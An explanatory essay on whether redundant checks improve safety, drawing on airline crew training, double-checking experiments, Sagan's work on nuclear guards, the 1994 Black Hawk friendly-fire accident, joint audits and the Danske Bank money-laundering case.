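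By the time of the accident study, the FAA was recommending three stages of training. Pilots first learn the ideas in a classroom. They then practise them as a full crew in a simulator and watch recordings of their performance. After that, instructors and managers regularly reinforce what they learned. The training teaches captains to invite objections and first officers to raise them. The NTSB wanted all large US airlines to provide it.

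It also proposed that the pilot flying should sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, because a monitoring pilot whose colleague flies perfectly gets no practice at challenging. It acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits back to real flights, but argued that the practice was worth the risk. Planted mistakes would also let an airline count how many its first officers noticed and how many they challenged, which it cannot do from accident reports or cockpit observations. To find out what first officers had noticed, the airline would have to ask them afterwards.

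The evidence that CRM works is weaker than its reputation suggests. FAA guidance cited research in which pilots' attitudes improved after initial training, then tended to slip back without refreshers, but better attitudes don't show that crews catch more errors. The accident study couldn't compare crews with and without classroom CRM training, because more than 90 percent of the crew members whose training history was known fell into the same category.

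GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, examined 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines from 1983 through 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them. In at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. This finding supports the idea that crews need CRM skills, but it doesn't show that training provides them. Like the 84 percent figure, it comes only from flights that went wrong.

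Dismukes and Berman observed crews after most airlines had begun teaching CRM, and first officers still caught only about one in eight of their captains' deviations. They feared that the training had become a formality as airlines cut costs. But nobody had made the same observations before CRM, so the figure might have been lower without it. It would be more informative to plant errors and compare how randomly chosen crews with and without the training handle them, although airlines might now be unwilling to leave a group untrained.

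Some of the most promising techniques that Dismukes and Berman describe depend less on courage. One first officer paused after entering a change in the flight computer so that the captain could read it before it took effect, and the two pilots then did this for every such entry on the flight. The pause gave the captain a reason and time to look. Dismukes and Berman also suggest requiring the pilot monitoring to state the size of a deviation, as in "20 knots fast". A first officer may find that easier to say than "you should abandon this landing", because it means reporting an instrument reading rather than questioning the captain's judgement. A busy captain also learns exactly what is wrong. First officers would still need to speak up when the problem is a decision that no instrument measures.

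### Two checkers against one outside hospitals

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine experiments and other quantitative studies outside healthcare: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four in psychology that used proofreading or searching for items in a display. Most were of fair quality, and none found that two people detected errors better than one.

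Several of these nine results are probably not new. The three chemical studies closely match the Berlin experiments, which simulated work in a chemical plant, and the two aviation studies match the work of Skitka, Mosier and colleagues. The match isn't certain, but it is likely enough that the review's total shouldn't be added to the evidence from those experiments. If the Berlin work is included, "none" also needs a qualification, because teams in one of those experiments did outperform a single person when each member expected individual feedback.

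Failing to find an advantage also doesn't prove that there is none. The first Berlin experiment, for example, was too small to rule out a useful advantage. The review is best read as showing how little research supports a practice that many industries have used for decades. McMullan and colleagues call for studies that compare different ways of checking, since a second person may help under one procedure but not another.

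McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), including Westbrook, who led the Sydney hospital study, then ran such a comparison in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. The 198 participants worked in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route in a 32-minute simulation. Checking independently led to more accurate answers than checking collaboratively. Participants also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Interruptions had no measurable effect.

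This is direct evidence that independence itself matters, which is hard to get from the nursing trials because they compared double-checks with single checks. But everyone in the rail simulation worked with a partner, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of pair did better than one person checking alone. Collaborative pairs might have done worse than one person, and independent pairs no better.

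In the 2026 nursing trial, independent pairs caught more errors than single nurses did, which supplies part of the missing comparison. Together, the two experiments favour an independent pair over both one checker and a collaborative pair. But they don't show whether one careful checker does better than a collaborative pair, which is the choice many hospitals and airlines face when independent checking takes too long. Settling that would take a single experiment that tests all three arrangements on the same errors. Those errors should include poor decisions as well as wrong settings, because a pilot can verify every switch and still say nothing while the captain continues a bad approach.

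## Latent conditions and the side effects of adding guards

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are mistakes by pilots, nurses and others at the "sharp end" of a system, and they affect safety at once. For example, when a first officer says nothing about a captain's bad approach, the consequences follow within minutes. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* explains that latent failures come from managers, regulators and others at the "blunt end". A latent condition is a weakness that earlier decisions built into a system and that stays unnoticed until other failures combine with it. A hospital that buys two drugs in near-identical vials has created a latent condition, though nothing may happen until a tired nurse reaches for the wrong vial.

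Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm occurring when they line up in every slice. An older model, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* dates to the 1930s, represented an accident as a row of falling dominoes, most of which stood for a person's faults. Reason's model also draws attention to the organization.

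Taken literally, though, holes that open and close at random would again mean that checks fail independently. But a latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. For example, a staffing cut can tire both the nurse who prepares a drug and the nurse who checks it. The picture also leaves out how one slice can affect another.

### How a working layer hides a failing one

Suppose doctors at a hospital write 100 wrong orders a year. A pharmacist misses 10 of them, a nurse catches nine of those, and one reaches a patient. Then the pharmacy loses staff and misses 30 a year. The nurse still catches nine in ten, so 27 are stopped and three reach patients.

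Three harmed patients in a year would not prove that anything had changed, because if the average is one, chance alone produces three or more in about 8 percent of years. A rise in the nurse's catches from nine to 27 would be unmistakable if somebody counted them. But many nurses correct errors without reporting them, so the pharmacy gets no sign that its check has got worse, and nobody fixes it. If managers then decide that errors are rare enough to give the nurse less time, and she too begins to miss 30 percent, nine wrong orders a year will reach patients.

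People can also mistake a near miss for proof that the defences work. Paté-Cornell (2025) cites the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew had earlier ignored several near misses. The well and its blowout preventer had not yet failed catastrophically, and the crew hoped they would not fail during the crew's time on duty.

### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons: an extra guard can add a new way for the whole defence to fail, guards may do less when there are more of them, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

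### Common-mode failure

Sagan uses jet engines to explain the first problem, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. For illustration, Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the numbers easy to read.

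| Engines | Aircraft lost if failures never spread | Aircraft lost if 40% of failures spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 15.1% |

An aircraft is safest with two engines, and three are worse than one. Making the engines more reliable doesn't change this order. When failures are rare, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 0.8 times one engine's failure rate with two engines and 1.2 times with three. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis in choosing two engines for its 777.

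Yellman (2006), who thinks that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, separates failures that one unit induces in another from failures with a common external cause. Adding a unit creates more opportunities for the first kind but not the second. Each extra engine on an aircraft, for example, is another place for a fire to start. Volcanic ash can stop four engines as easily as two, which limits the benefit of extra engines, but adding them doesn't make ash more likely. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, say that redundant parts rarely fail independently but that adding one generally still makes system failure less likely.

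*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) retells a dangerous example that Sagan found in the US nuclear warning system. A radar at Thule watched an important route for Soviet missiles. If it went silent, commanders would not know whether the cause was an attack or a communications fault, so the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. One of these B-52s crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the base and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they might in an attack.

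A guard who works for the attackers is a guard force's equivalent of an engine fire. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has a 4.9 percent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that a larger force can survive a traitor more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to post two together wherever a person alone could cause a catastrophe, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes.

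Bunn's answer works when a traitor has to win a gun battle against the other guards, but some traitors can do their harm without one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards after her crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of them shot her dead that October, even though her other guards were loyal. If one guard alone can reach the target, adding guards without pairing them mostly adds risk.

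### Shirking

Backup guards, unlike backup engines, know that there are others. Sagan thinks this is where engineers' theory of redundancy goes wrong when people apply it to organizations. He calls the result "social shirking", which covers both diffusion of responsibility and the loafing measured in laboratory studies.

Bunn's illustration starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn points out that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force never becomes useless in this way. The table applies both rules, along with a milder one that Bunn also tried, and assumes that guards fail independently and that one guard's success is enough.

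| Guards | Lose 15 points per extra guard | Lose 15% per extra guard | Lose 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

Bunn finds proportional losses more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and experienced managers would presumably notice if six guards provided no protection. This is weak evidence because most sites never face an attack that would reveal the problem. Darley and Latané's bystander experiment gives somewhat better support. The presence of one other listener cut the share of students who reported the seizure by 23 percentage points. If each further listener had done the same, nobody in a group of five would have reported it, but 31 percent did.

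Bunn adds causes of decline that Sagan left out. A site that expands in a hurry may make its guards work overtime, hold down their pay or rush their background checks, and interviews suggested that all three happened at some US plants after 2001. But adding guards could also make each one more effective. Some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and having more colleagues might persuade them to stay.

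Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), blames shirking for the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. They might have, but a hundred conscientious people could also miss it if they all relied on the same wrong drawing, and we can't tell from the number of reviewers which happened.

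### Overcompensation

Overcompensation means taking more risk because added safeguards make a system seem safer. Sagan cites research finding that child poisonings rose after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Behaviour has to change a great deal to cancel a safeguard's benefit. If a cap stops four in five children who get hold of a bottle, parents would have to leave bottles within reach five times as often before poisonings returned to their old level. A smaller change reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. Overcompensation is most dangerous when people overestimate the safeguard, because they then take risks it can't protect against.

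Sagan thinks this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, the second in case hot gas got past the first. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, warned that cold might slow the first ring's movement into place. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the joint leaked.

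Others explain the decision differently. An underlying theme of the official inquiry was that managers gave in to pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers were following NASA's rules, which had gradually come to treat a known problem as acceptable. Sagan replies that the managers discussed the cold openly, which fits poorly with the idea that they simply gave in to pressure, and that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time. The managers' accounts support Sagan's explanation, but they gave them after the disaster, when trusting a backup may have been easier to admit than giving in to pressure. These explanations can all be partly true. Overcompensation helps explain why the shuttle flew, and a common-mode failure explains why the backup didn't save it.

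### What a simulation found

Nobody has published data on how real guard forces perform at different sizes, so Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulation begins with two nuclear sites that together need ten guards but have eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more guards. Without side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

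The results supported Sagan on common-mode failure and shirking, but only common-mode failure reduced security on its own. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the organization could properly supervise ten guards and that this capacity never grew. Once the force exceeded that capacity by a fifth, each guard's chance of being an infiltrator became 20 times as high. Infiltrators strengthened the attackers, so managers hired more guards, and supervision got even worse. When supervision capacity could grow with hiring, security recovered even with all three mechanisms operating. The simulation is therefore evidence less against large guard forces than against hiring guards faster than an organization can supervise them.

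Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, but didn't cause a lasting loss of security. That result also depends on the assumption that no guard's effectiveness could fall below 55 percent, which meant that continued hiring always made up the loss eventually. In the short run, the model's equations do allow added guards to reduce security. Ten guards do the work of ten fully effective ones, but 12 do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 17 to get back to ten.

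Overcompensation had no such effect by itself. When security looked adequate, managers opened more sites, and the number of guards grew too. In the full model, this growth eventually produced more guards than the organization could supervise. Starting with weaker terrorists only delayed the problem. The simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions were estimated rather than measured.

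Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Apostolakis doubts that adding guards counts as redundancy, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job. This is a good point about fighting, where a second guard adds strength against attackers whom one guard couldn't defeat alone. But one guard can notice an intruder and raise the alarm, so a second who watches the same fence is a backup in the engineers' sense. Sagan's worry about shirking therefore applies better to watching than to fighting.

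Bunn concludes that the effects Sagan describes show only that sites need to think carefully about how many guards they use, and Sagan agrees. Bunn proposes using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage with laser-tag equipment as a source of evidence. Teams independent of the guards could vary the number of guards and compare the results. These tests would reveal less about shirking, because guards know when a test is under way and are unlikely to slack off during it.

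### Design and operation

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, distinguishes the logic of designing a system from the logic of operating it. A designer may add a second safeguard that has no technical connection to the first, but the people who work with them can still make the two dependent on each other, because each group adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the other is doing. Carroll's example is from 14 April 1994, when US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

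The aircraft belonged to an operation that protected Kurds by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. A radar aircraft, an AWACS, tracked and directed flights. Two F-15 fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. Pilots could query another aircraft electronically. They had to identify it by sight before firing and report anything unknown to a commander aboard the AWACS.

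Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct how these defences failed. The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. An official exception allowed this because they often flew to an army base just inside the border, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews reported to the AWACS, whose controllers labelled the helicopters on their screens. Shortly after the fighters arrived, the helicopters flew among mountains, their radar signals faded, and the helicopter symbol disappeared from the screens.

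The lead fighter pilot picked up a slow, low aircraft on radar and reported it. An AWACS controller replied that he had no contact there. The pilot's electronic queries failed to identify it as friendly, except for about a second when one system showed the right response. When he reported it again, a controller confirmed a contact but didn't say that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past once, checked a book of silhouettes and decided that he had seen Iraqi Hind helicopters.

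The leader announced that the helicopters were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader took it as agreement. According to Carroll, each pilot assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly. The wingman's check was also primed, because he had heard "Iraqi" before he replied. If he had been required to name the helicopter type before hearing the leader's answer, his uncertainty would have been much harder to miss.

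### What everyone thought someone else had checked

US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq* quotes a *New York Times* report that some AWACS controllers knew the helicopters were American. None of them warned the fighters. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributes their silence to a weak team and diffuse responsibility. No one on board was clearly responsible for giving a warning, though many people could have.

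GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigation, reports that the commander aboard could have stopped the attack. His superior had repeated the rule about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots initially ignored an order to break off an intercept, but the pilots never contacted him. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry.

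Snook also examines how the separate services failed to coordinate. The air commander had tactical control of every aircraft in the zone, but the army ran its own helicopters. The helicopters used a different radio frequency from the fighters, and the operation's commander testified that he had been told this was a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The arrangement could have worked only if the fighter pilots also had instructions for reaching the helicopters, but the written orders left Black Hawks off the list of aircraft that needed an ordinary radio signal. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but they got new radios after the accident.

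Even the first official comments rested on an assumption that others had done their part. The crews should have held a planning meeting the day before to share routes, times and frequencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reports that a US general said it was safe to assume the meeting had taken place, "as a matter of routine".

Snook calls the underlying process practical drift. Each group gradually replaces written rules with habits that suit its own work, while still expecting other groups to follow the rules. In Iraq, entering early made sense for the army's helicopter crews, and given the orders, the fighter pilots reasonably believed that nobody friendly could be there. These habits did no harm until they combined. Norman describes a similar problem with dedicated workers, who get round safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping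 open locked doors.

The case is limited as evidence because the pilots gave their accounts while under investigation for negligent homicide, and the lead pilot had not switched on his video recorder. It also does not show that fewer layers would have been safer. A fighter pilot with no wingman and no AWACS might have looked more carefully, or he might have fired just as quickly with nobody able to stop him.

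### The case for overlapping organizations

Landau, the political scientist who applied redundancy to organizations, thought reformers were wrong to treat duplication as waste. An agency with no backup can fail completely when one office does, whereas an overlapping agency can take over. Farnam Street quotes a later version of the argument by Jonathan Bendor. He multiplies the failure rates of a car's brake circuits, on the stated condition that a fault in one circuit does not impair another. Sagan objects that organizations often fail to meet this condition.

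Researchers who studied aircraft carriers found redundancy necessary even in routine peacetime operations. In a passage reproduced in Remembered Sky's *Part 3*, they distinguish duplication, where two units do the same job, from overlap, where their jobs partly coincide. They describe managers who remove both in the name of efficiency as enemies of reliability. They also say each kind brings its own stresses, so they disagree with Sagan less than it first appears.

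Whether adding a unit makes a system safer depends largely on how safe the system already is. Let L be the chance that the system fails without the new unit, s the share of those failures that the unit would prevent, and h the chance that the unit causes a failure of its own. With the unit, the chance of failure is about L(1 − s) + h, so adding it helps only if h is less than sL. Shirking and overcompensation reduce s, and can make it negative if they are strong enough.

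If a benefits office wrongly rejects one claim in 100, a second office that would correct half of those mistakes is worth having if it introduces errors into fewer than one claim in 200. If a nuclear site has a one in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year, new guards who would prevent half of those attacks must add less than a one in 20,000 annual chance of disaster, including the risk from a traitor among them. Landau's prediction should therefore hold for ordinary offices that make frequent mistakes, and Sagan's is more likely to hold where failure is already rare and an extra person gains the power to cause it.

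Feedback matters too, because Landau's overlapping agencies can correct one another only if each finds out what the others missed. A crew on a carrier's flight deck will usually find out quickly if the backup it relies on isn't working, and a claimant who is wrongly refused can complain. But guards at a nuclear site may go decades without an attack, and the fighter pilots over Iraq had no routine way to learn that the army was using different rules.

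## When checks are divided among separate organizations

The fighter pilots and helicopter crews over Iraq served in the same military, but separate companies have different owners, and each mostly bears the consequences of its own mistakes. This may help them check one another, since an employee who finds a problem at another firm doesn't risk offending a shared boss. But each firm saves money when another does the work, and it may never see how well the other did it.

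Evidence on which effect is stronger comes mainly from auditing, where researchers can compare many companies' accounts, and from one money-laundering scandal that several authorities investigated in detail.

### Two audit firms and one opinion

A company's auditor examines its accounts and says publicly whether they give a fair picture. In a joint audit, two firms plan the work together, divide it, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. France has required joint audits since 1984 for listed companies that publish group accounts, and Denmark required them for all listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to the International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*.

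When two firms sign a joint audit, they may have divided the work. If one examines the company's stock and the other its loans, each part gets one full check and one review. The reviewer already knows the first firm's conclusion, so the review has the weakness of a primed check. A joint audit may still help. Companies pay their auditors, and a firm that fears losing a client may accept doubtful figures, but it may be less willing to do so if a rival will read its work. The European Commission has suggested that joint audits make auditors more sceptical by making them more accountable.

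*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a mathematical model to challenge the idea that two firms audit better than one. When a big firm and a small firm share an audit in the model, each can rely on the other's effort, which may make their evidence less precise.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that missing a major misstatement would cost €10 million in damages, and that an extra test costs €80,000 and lowers the chance of a miss by one percentage point. A firm working alone would run the test because it saves €100,000 in damages on average. In a joint audit where the bigger firm would pay €6 million of the damages and the smaller one €4 million, the test saves the bigger firm €60,000 on average and the smaller one €40,000. Neither has a reason to pay for the test alone, although it still saves them €100,000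 together.

The problem comes from dividing the damages. If a scandal would cost each firm the full €10 million in lost clients, the test would be worth running for either firm, though each would rather the other paid for it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. In Denmark, a firm that was not negligent in a joint audit may avoid liability, which rewards each firm for doing its own part carefully. The rule also gives a firm a reason to look for mistakes in its partner's part only if courts treat a poor review of that part as negligence.

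### After Denmark dropped the rule

After the Danish requirement ended in 2005, researchers could compare companies that kept two auditors with companies that switched to one. They had no count of the errors auditors missed, so they used an indirect measure called abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet turned into cash, such as sales to customers who still owe money, and they depend partly on judgement. If they are much larger than a statistical model predicts, managers may have overstated profit, and a good auditor should have objected.

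*Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) examined fees and abnormal accruals at Danish listed companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010, and found that joint audits were associated with higher fees. Research based on company records has not found that joint audits improve quality, according to *Who's Watching?* by Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander. Most Danish finance directors surveyed for *From joint to single audits* thought that a Big Four audit firm did as good a job alone as in a joint audit. But finance directors are not ideal judges of audit quality, because an auditor who finds more problems makes their work harder.

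The effect of the Danish change is hard to measure. After 2005 companies decided for themselves whether to keep a second auditor, and those with complicated accounts may have decided differently from the rest. The 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the period that Lesage and colleagues studied. Denmark also has few listed companies, so a modest improvement in quality would be easy to miss.

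A French study offers some evidence against the worry about pairing big and small firms. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* describes the study, by Marmousez, of 177 listed companies, in which audits by one Big Four firm and one smaller firm showed higher quality than audits by two Big Four firms. This doesn't refute Deng and colleagues, because it compares two kinds of joint audit rather than joint audits with single audits. Mazars is also a smaller firm that would gain work from joint audits, so it has an interest in which studies it presents.

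A student thesis by El Hamdi reports that earlier research linked voluntary joint audits with higher quality but found no such link for compulsory ones. Optional and required double-checks differed in the same way at the Sydney hospital. Auditors may work better when the client wants a second opinion, or careful companies may be more likely to ask for one.

The extra cost may be large. The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that French companies pay 34.9 percent more for their audits than British companies and 61.3 percent more than Italian ones, after adjusting for differences between clients and between audits. Other national differences could explain some of that gap, but the Danish fees show the same pattern, so requiring a second firm probably does raise costs. Nobody has shown that it improves quality. None of these comparisons measured how hard each firm worked, so free-riding between audit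 firms remains a theoretical prediction.

### Relying on another bank's checks

Banks often check the same payment one after another, whereas joint auditors work side by side. Suppose a company with an account in Tallinn wants to pay a supplier in dollars. Its bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent, and sends the payment through that account. The Tallinn bank is supposed to know who owns the company and where its money comes from. The correspondent has never met the company and sees little beyond the payment and what the Tallinn bank tells it.

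The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, lets a bank rely on another institution for some customer checks, but the bank keeps ultimate responsibility for them. Without this rule, the bank could blame the other institution for a failed check and would have little reason to find out whether the checks were done properly.

Correspondent banking involves a looser kind of reliance, in which a correspondent must check the bank it serves but doesn't normally repeat that bank's checks on every customer. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020), the correspondent should consider the foreign bank's record on money laundering, the customers and markets it serves, and the rules in its home country. It must also monitor the relationship and have criteria for ending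 it. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* applies a similar principle within one corporate group. A Deutsche Bank subsidiary received compliance services from its sister companies but remained responsible for having adequate controls of its own.

### Danske Bank in Estonia

In 2007, Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired an Estonian business that served thousands of customers living abroad, many of them in Russia. About 10,000 such customers moved roughly €200 billion through the business over the next nine years, according to the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). Danske commissioned the report from Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that also advises it on other matters, and the firm doesn't present the work as fully independent.

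By 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority suspicious, though this does not prove that crimes occurred. Even a bank that follows every rule can rarely establish where a customer's money originally came from, because it may see only one step in each direction along a chain of payments.

| Organization | What it could see | What it relied on |
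|---|---|---|
| Estonian branch | Its own customers, and whoever paid them or received money from them | Customers' documents, and agents who brought in business |
| Danske's head office | The branch's reports and profits, but few details of customers or payments | The branch's description of its controls |
| US correspondents | Dollar payments, but often not the people behind the companies | Answers from the branch and head office |
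| Danish supervisor | The bank's replies and the Estonian supervisor's warnings | The bank's assurances, and Estonian inspections |

Head office saw so little partly because in 2008 it had cancelled a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system, after deciding the move would be too expensive. The branch also kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian.

### One source, repeated

When the Danish supervisor asked about the branch in 2012, branch staff wrote a memo that described a "prudent and well organized" business with automated monitoring of payments. The branch had no such monitoring, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as part of its guilty plea in the United States. The head of compliance in Copenhagen repeated many of the memo's claims in a letter to the supervisor without checking them. In April 2013 he told colleagues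 that the supervisor was now very worried because it had confirmed to US authorities that Danske met its requirements.

Assurances also went in the other direction. Bruun & Hjejle found that the branch reassured head office with the minutes of a 2013 meeting with the Estonian supervisor, although the minutes rested on information from the branch. The compliance department and the supervisor were largely passing on what the branch had said, so their agreement with it added little evidence, though an executive in Copenhagen might have found it reassuring.

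The supervisors relied on each other as well. In 2007 Danske's head of legal and its chief auditor told the Danish FSA, Denmark's financial supervisor, that there were no problems in Estonia. The FSA says it passed this on to its Estonian counterpart, and considered that the Estonian supervisor already knew the area because it had inspected the business that year. But that inspection had found deficiencies and led to an order to correct them. The FSA seems to have been reassured that an inspection had taken place, regardless of what it found.

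The Estonian central bank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia* lists five years between 2007 and 2014 in which the Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, reported its findings to the Danish supervisor. Finantsinspektsioon later complained that the Danes had "handled the bank softly". Both supervisors had reputations to defend, and Bruun & Hjejle note that the 2009 Estonian inspection report was less critical than the 2007 one.

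A warning from a senior employee at the branch finally alarmed head office in December 2013. Head office sent auditors early the next year, and within a few days they confirmed that some customers were shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, and that these customers' files contained false or insufficient information. Branch employees had carried out most of the earlier audits. The new auditors' independence probably helped, but the whistleblower had also told them where to look, so we can't separate the effect of their independence from that of the tip.

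### What the correspondents knew

Three banks handled most of the branch's known dollar payments. Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank, BofA, JPM Drawn into Danske Money Laundering Probe* (2018) identifies them as JPMorgan, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank, a German bank with a large New York operation. The Department of Justice does not name the three US correspondent banks it describes, but the dates of their dealings with Danske match the dates for these three.

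The correspondent that appears to be JPMorgan visited the branch in September 2008. Staff admitted that they had no automated monitoring and that they advised customers who attracted the correspondent's attention to split their business between several companies. Head office then said that there had been a misunderstanding and that automated monitoring would arrive by the end of 2009, but it never did. When the correspondent objected to one shell company in 2012, the branch replied that the account was closed, but the owner kept using three others.

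Employees of this correspondent later said they would have recommended leaving immediately if they had known the truth. Danske's lies clearly mattered, but those employees have an interest in stressing them. Their bank had heard in 2008 about the splitting of accounts and stayed for another five years.

Deutsche Bank also knew that the branch was risky. It rated the branch's risk at eight out of ten in 2007, nine in 2009 and ten in 2010. In 2011 it warned the branch that it might close the accounts. On 6 November 2013 a compliance director drafted a memo saying that there was a "basis for closure". The memo apparently reached nobody else while the relationship lasted, and two weeks later the same director argued for keeping the branch as a client and reducing the risk. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, Deutsche Bank stayed because it saw the branch as an important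 part of its worldwide business with Danske and believed that it could control the risk.

Deutsche Bank closed the accounts on 7 October 2015, after clearing more than $267 billion for the branch in about 1.6 million transactions. It had identified 340 of those transactions as suspicious, about one in 4,800. The department also found that the bank had no sufficiently specific criteria for ending such a relationship, so even the maximum score didn't force a decision. Its staff were like a first officer who says that an approach is unstable but continues the landing.

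The third correspondent is the clearest example of two organizations relying on each other's checks. In July 2013, before opening an account for the branch, it asked Danske's head office to confirm that the Estonian controls met Danish standards. A Danske manager said at once that the bank could not honestly do so. The head of compliance nevertheless told colleagues that the controls were good enough. He knew that the branch didn't screen incoming payments against sanctions lists, but reasoned that the correspondent's own screening would reject any that broke sanctions.

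The correspondent did screen names against a sanctions list, but this couldn't replace the missing check because such a filter will not recognize a listed person behind an unfamiliar shell company. It apparently never received the written confirmation it had asked for, but it opened the account in October based on a presentation and questionnaires, which contained false answers. After further reassurance in 2014, it cancelled a planned visit to Estonia.

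### A refused customer can go elsewhere

JPMorgan let the branch close its account voluntarily in 2013 because it wanted to keep its relationship with Danske, so its exit did not warn other correspondents as it should have. Danske told the new correspondent only that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer banks. A manager at the new correspondent later said that JPMorgan's concerns would have been important to know.

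Danske sent about $40 billion more for non-resident customers through the United States between 2014 and 2016. The new correspondent handled about $3.8 billion between October 2013 and January 2016, so most of the rest presumably went through Deutsche Bank. When Deutsche Bank stopped in late 2015, Danske moved the remaining payments to the new correspondent, which had asked Danske months earlier to stop sending payments for shell companies.

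One nurse's refusal is enough to stop an infusion, but a customer refused by one bank can try others and needs only one to accept. Suppose each of three banks wrongly accepts a suspicious customer 10 percent of the time, and their decisions are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Chance the customer gets through |
|---|---|
| All three banks must accept | 0.1% |
| Any one bank is enough | 27.1% |
| The banks always make the same decision | 10% |

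A customer who needs only one bank to say yes gets another chance with each extra bank, so the system is safer when the banks' decisions depend on each other. Not telling the next bank about a refusal is a form of blinding, but here it protected the customer. The same would be true of AI companies if a user refused by one could turn to another.

If banks share refusals, one bank's mistake could lead others to turn away an honest customer. Deutsche Bank's relationship manager argued that people living under corrupt governments had good reasons to keep money abroad, and some of the branch's customers may have been in that position. Sharing the facts behind a refusal would be fairer than sharing only the decision, because the next bank could judge for itself. But secrecy rules covering the formal reports that banks file about suspicious customers limit how much they can share.

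### What the boundary protected, and what it didn't

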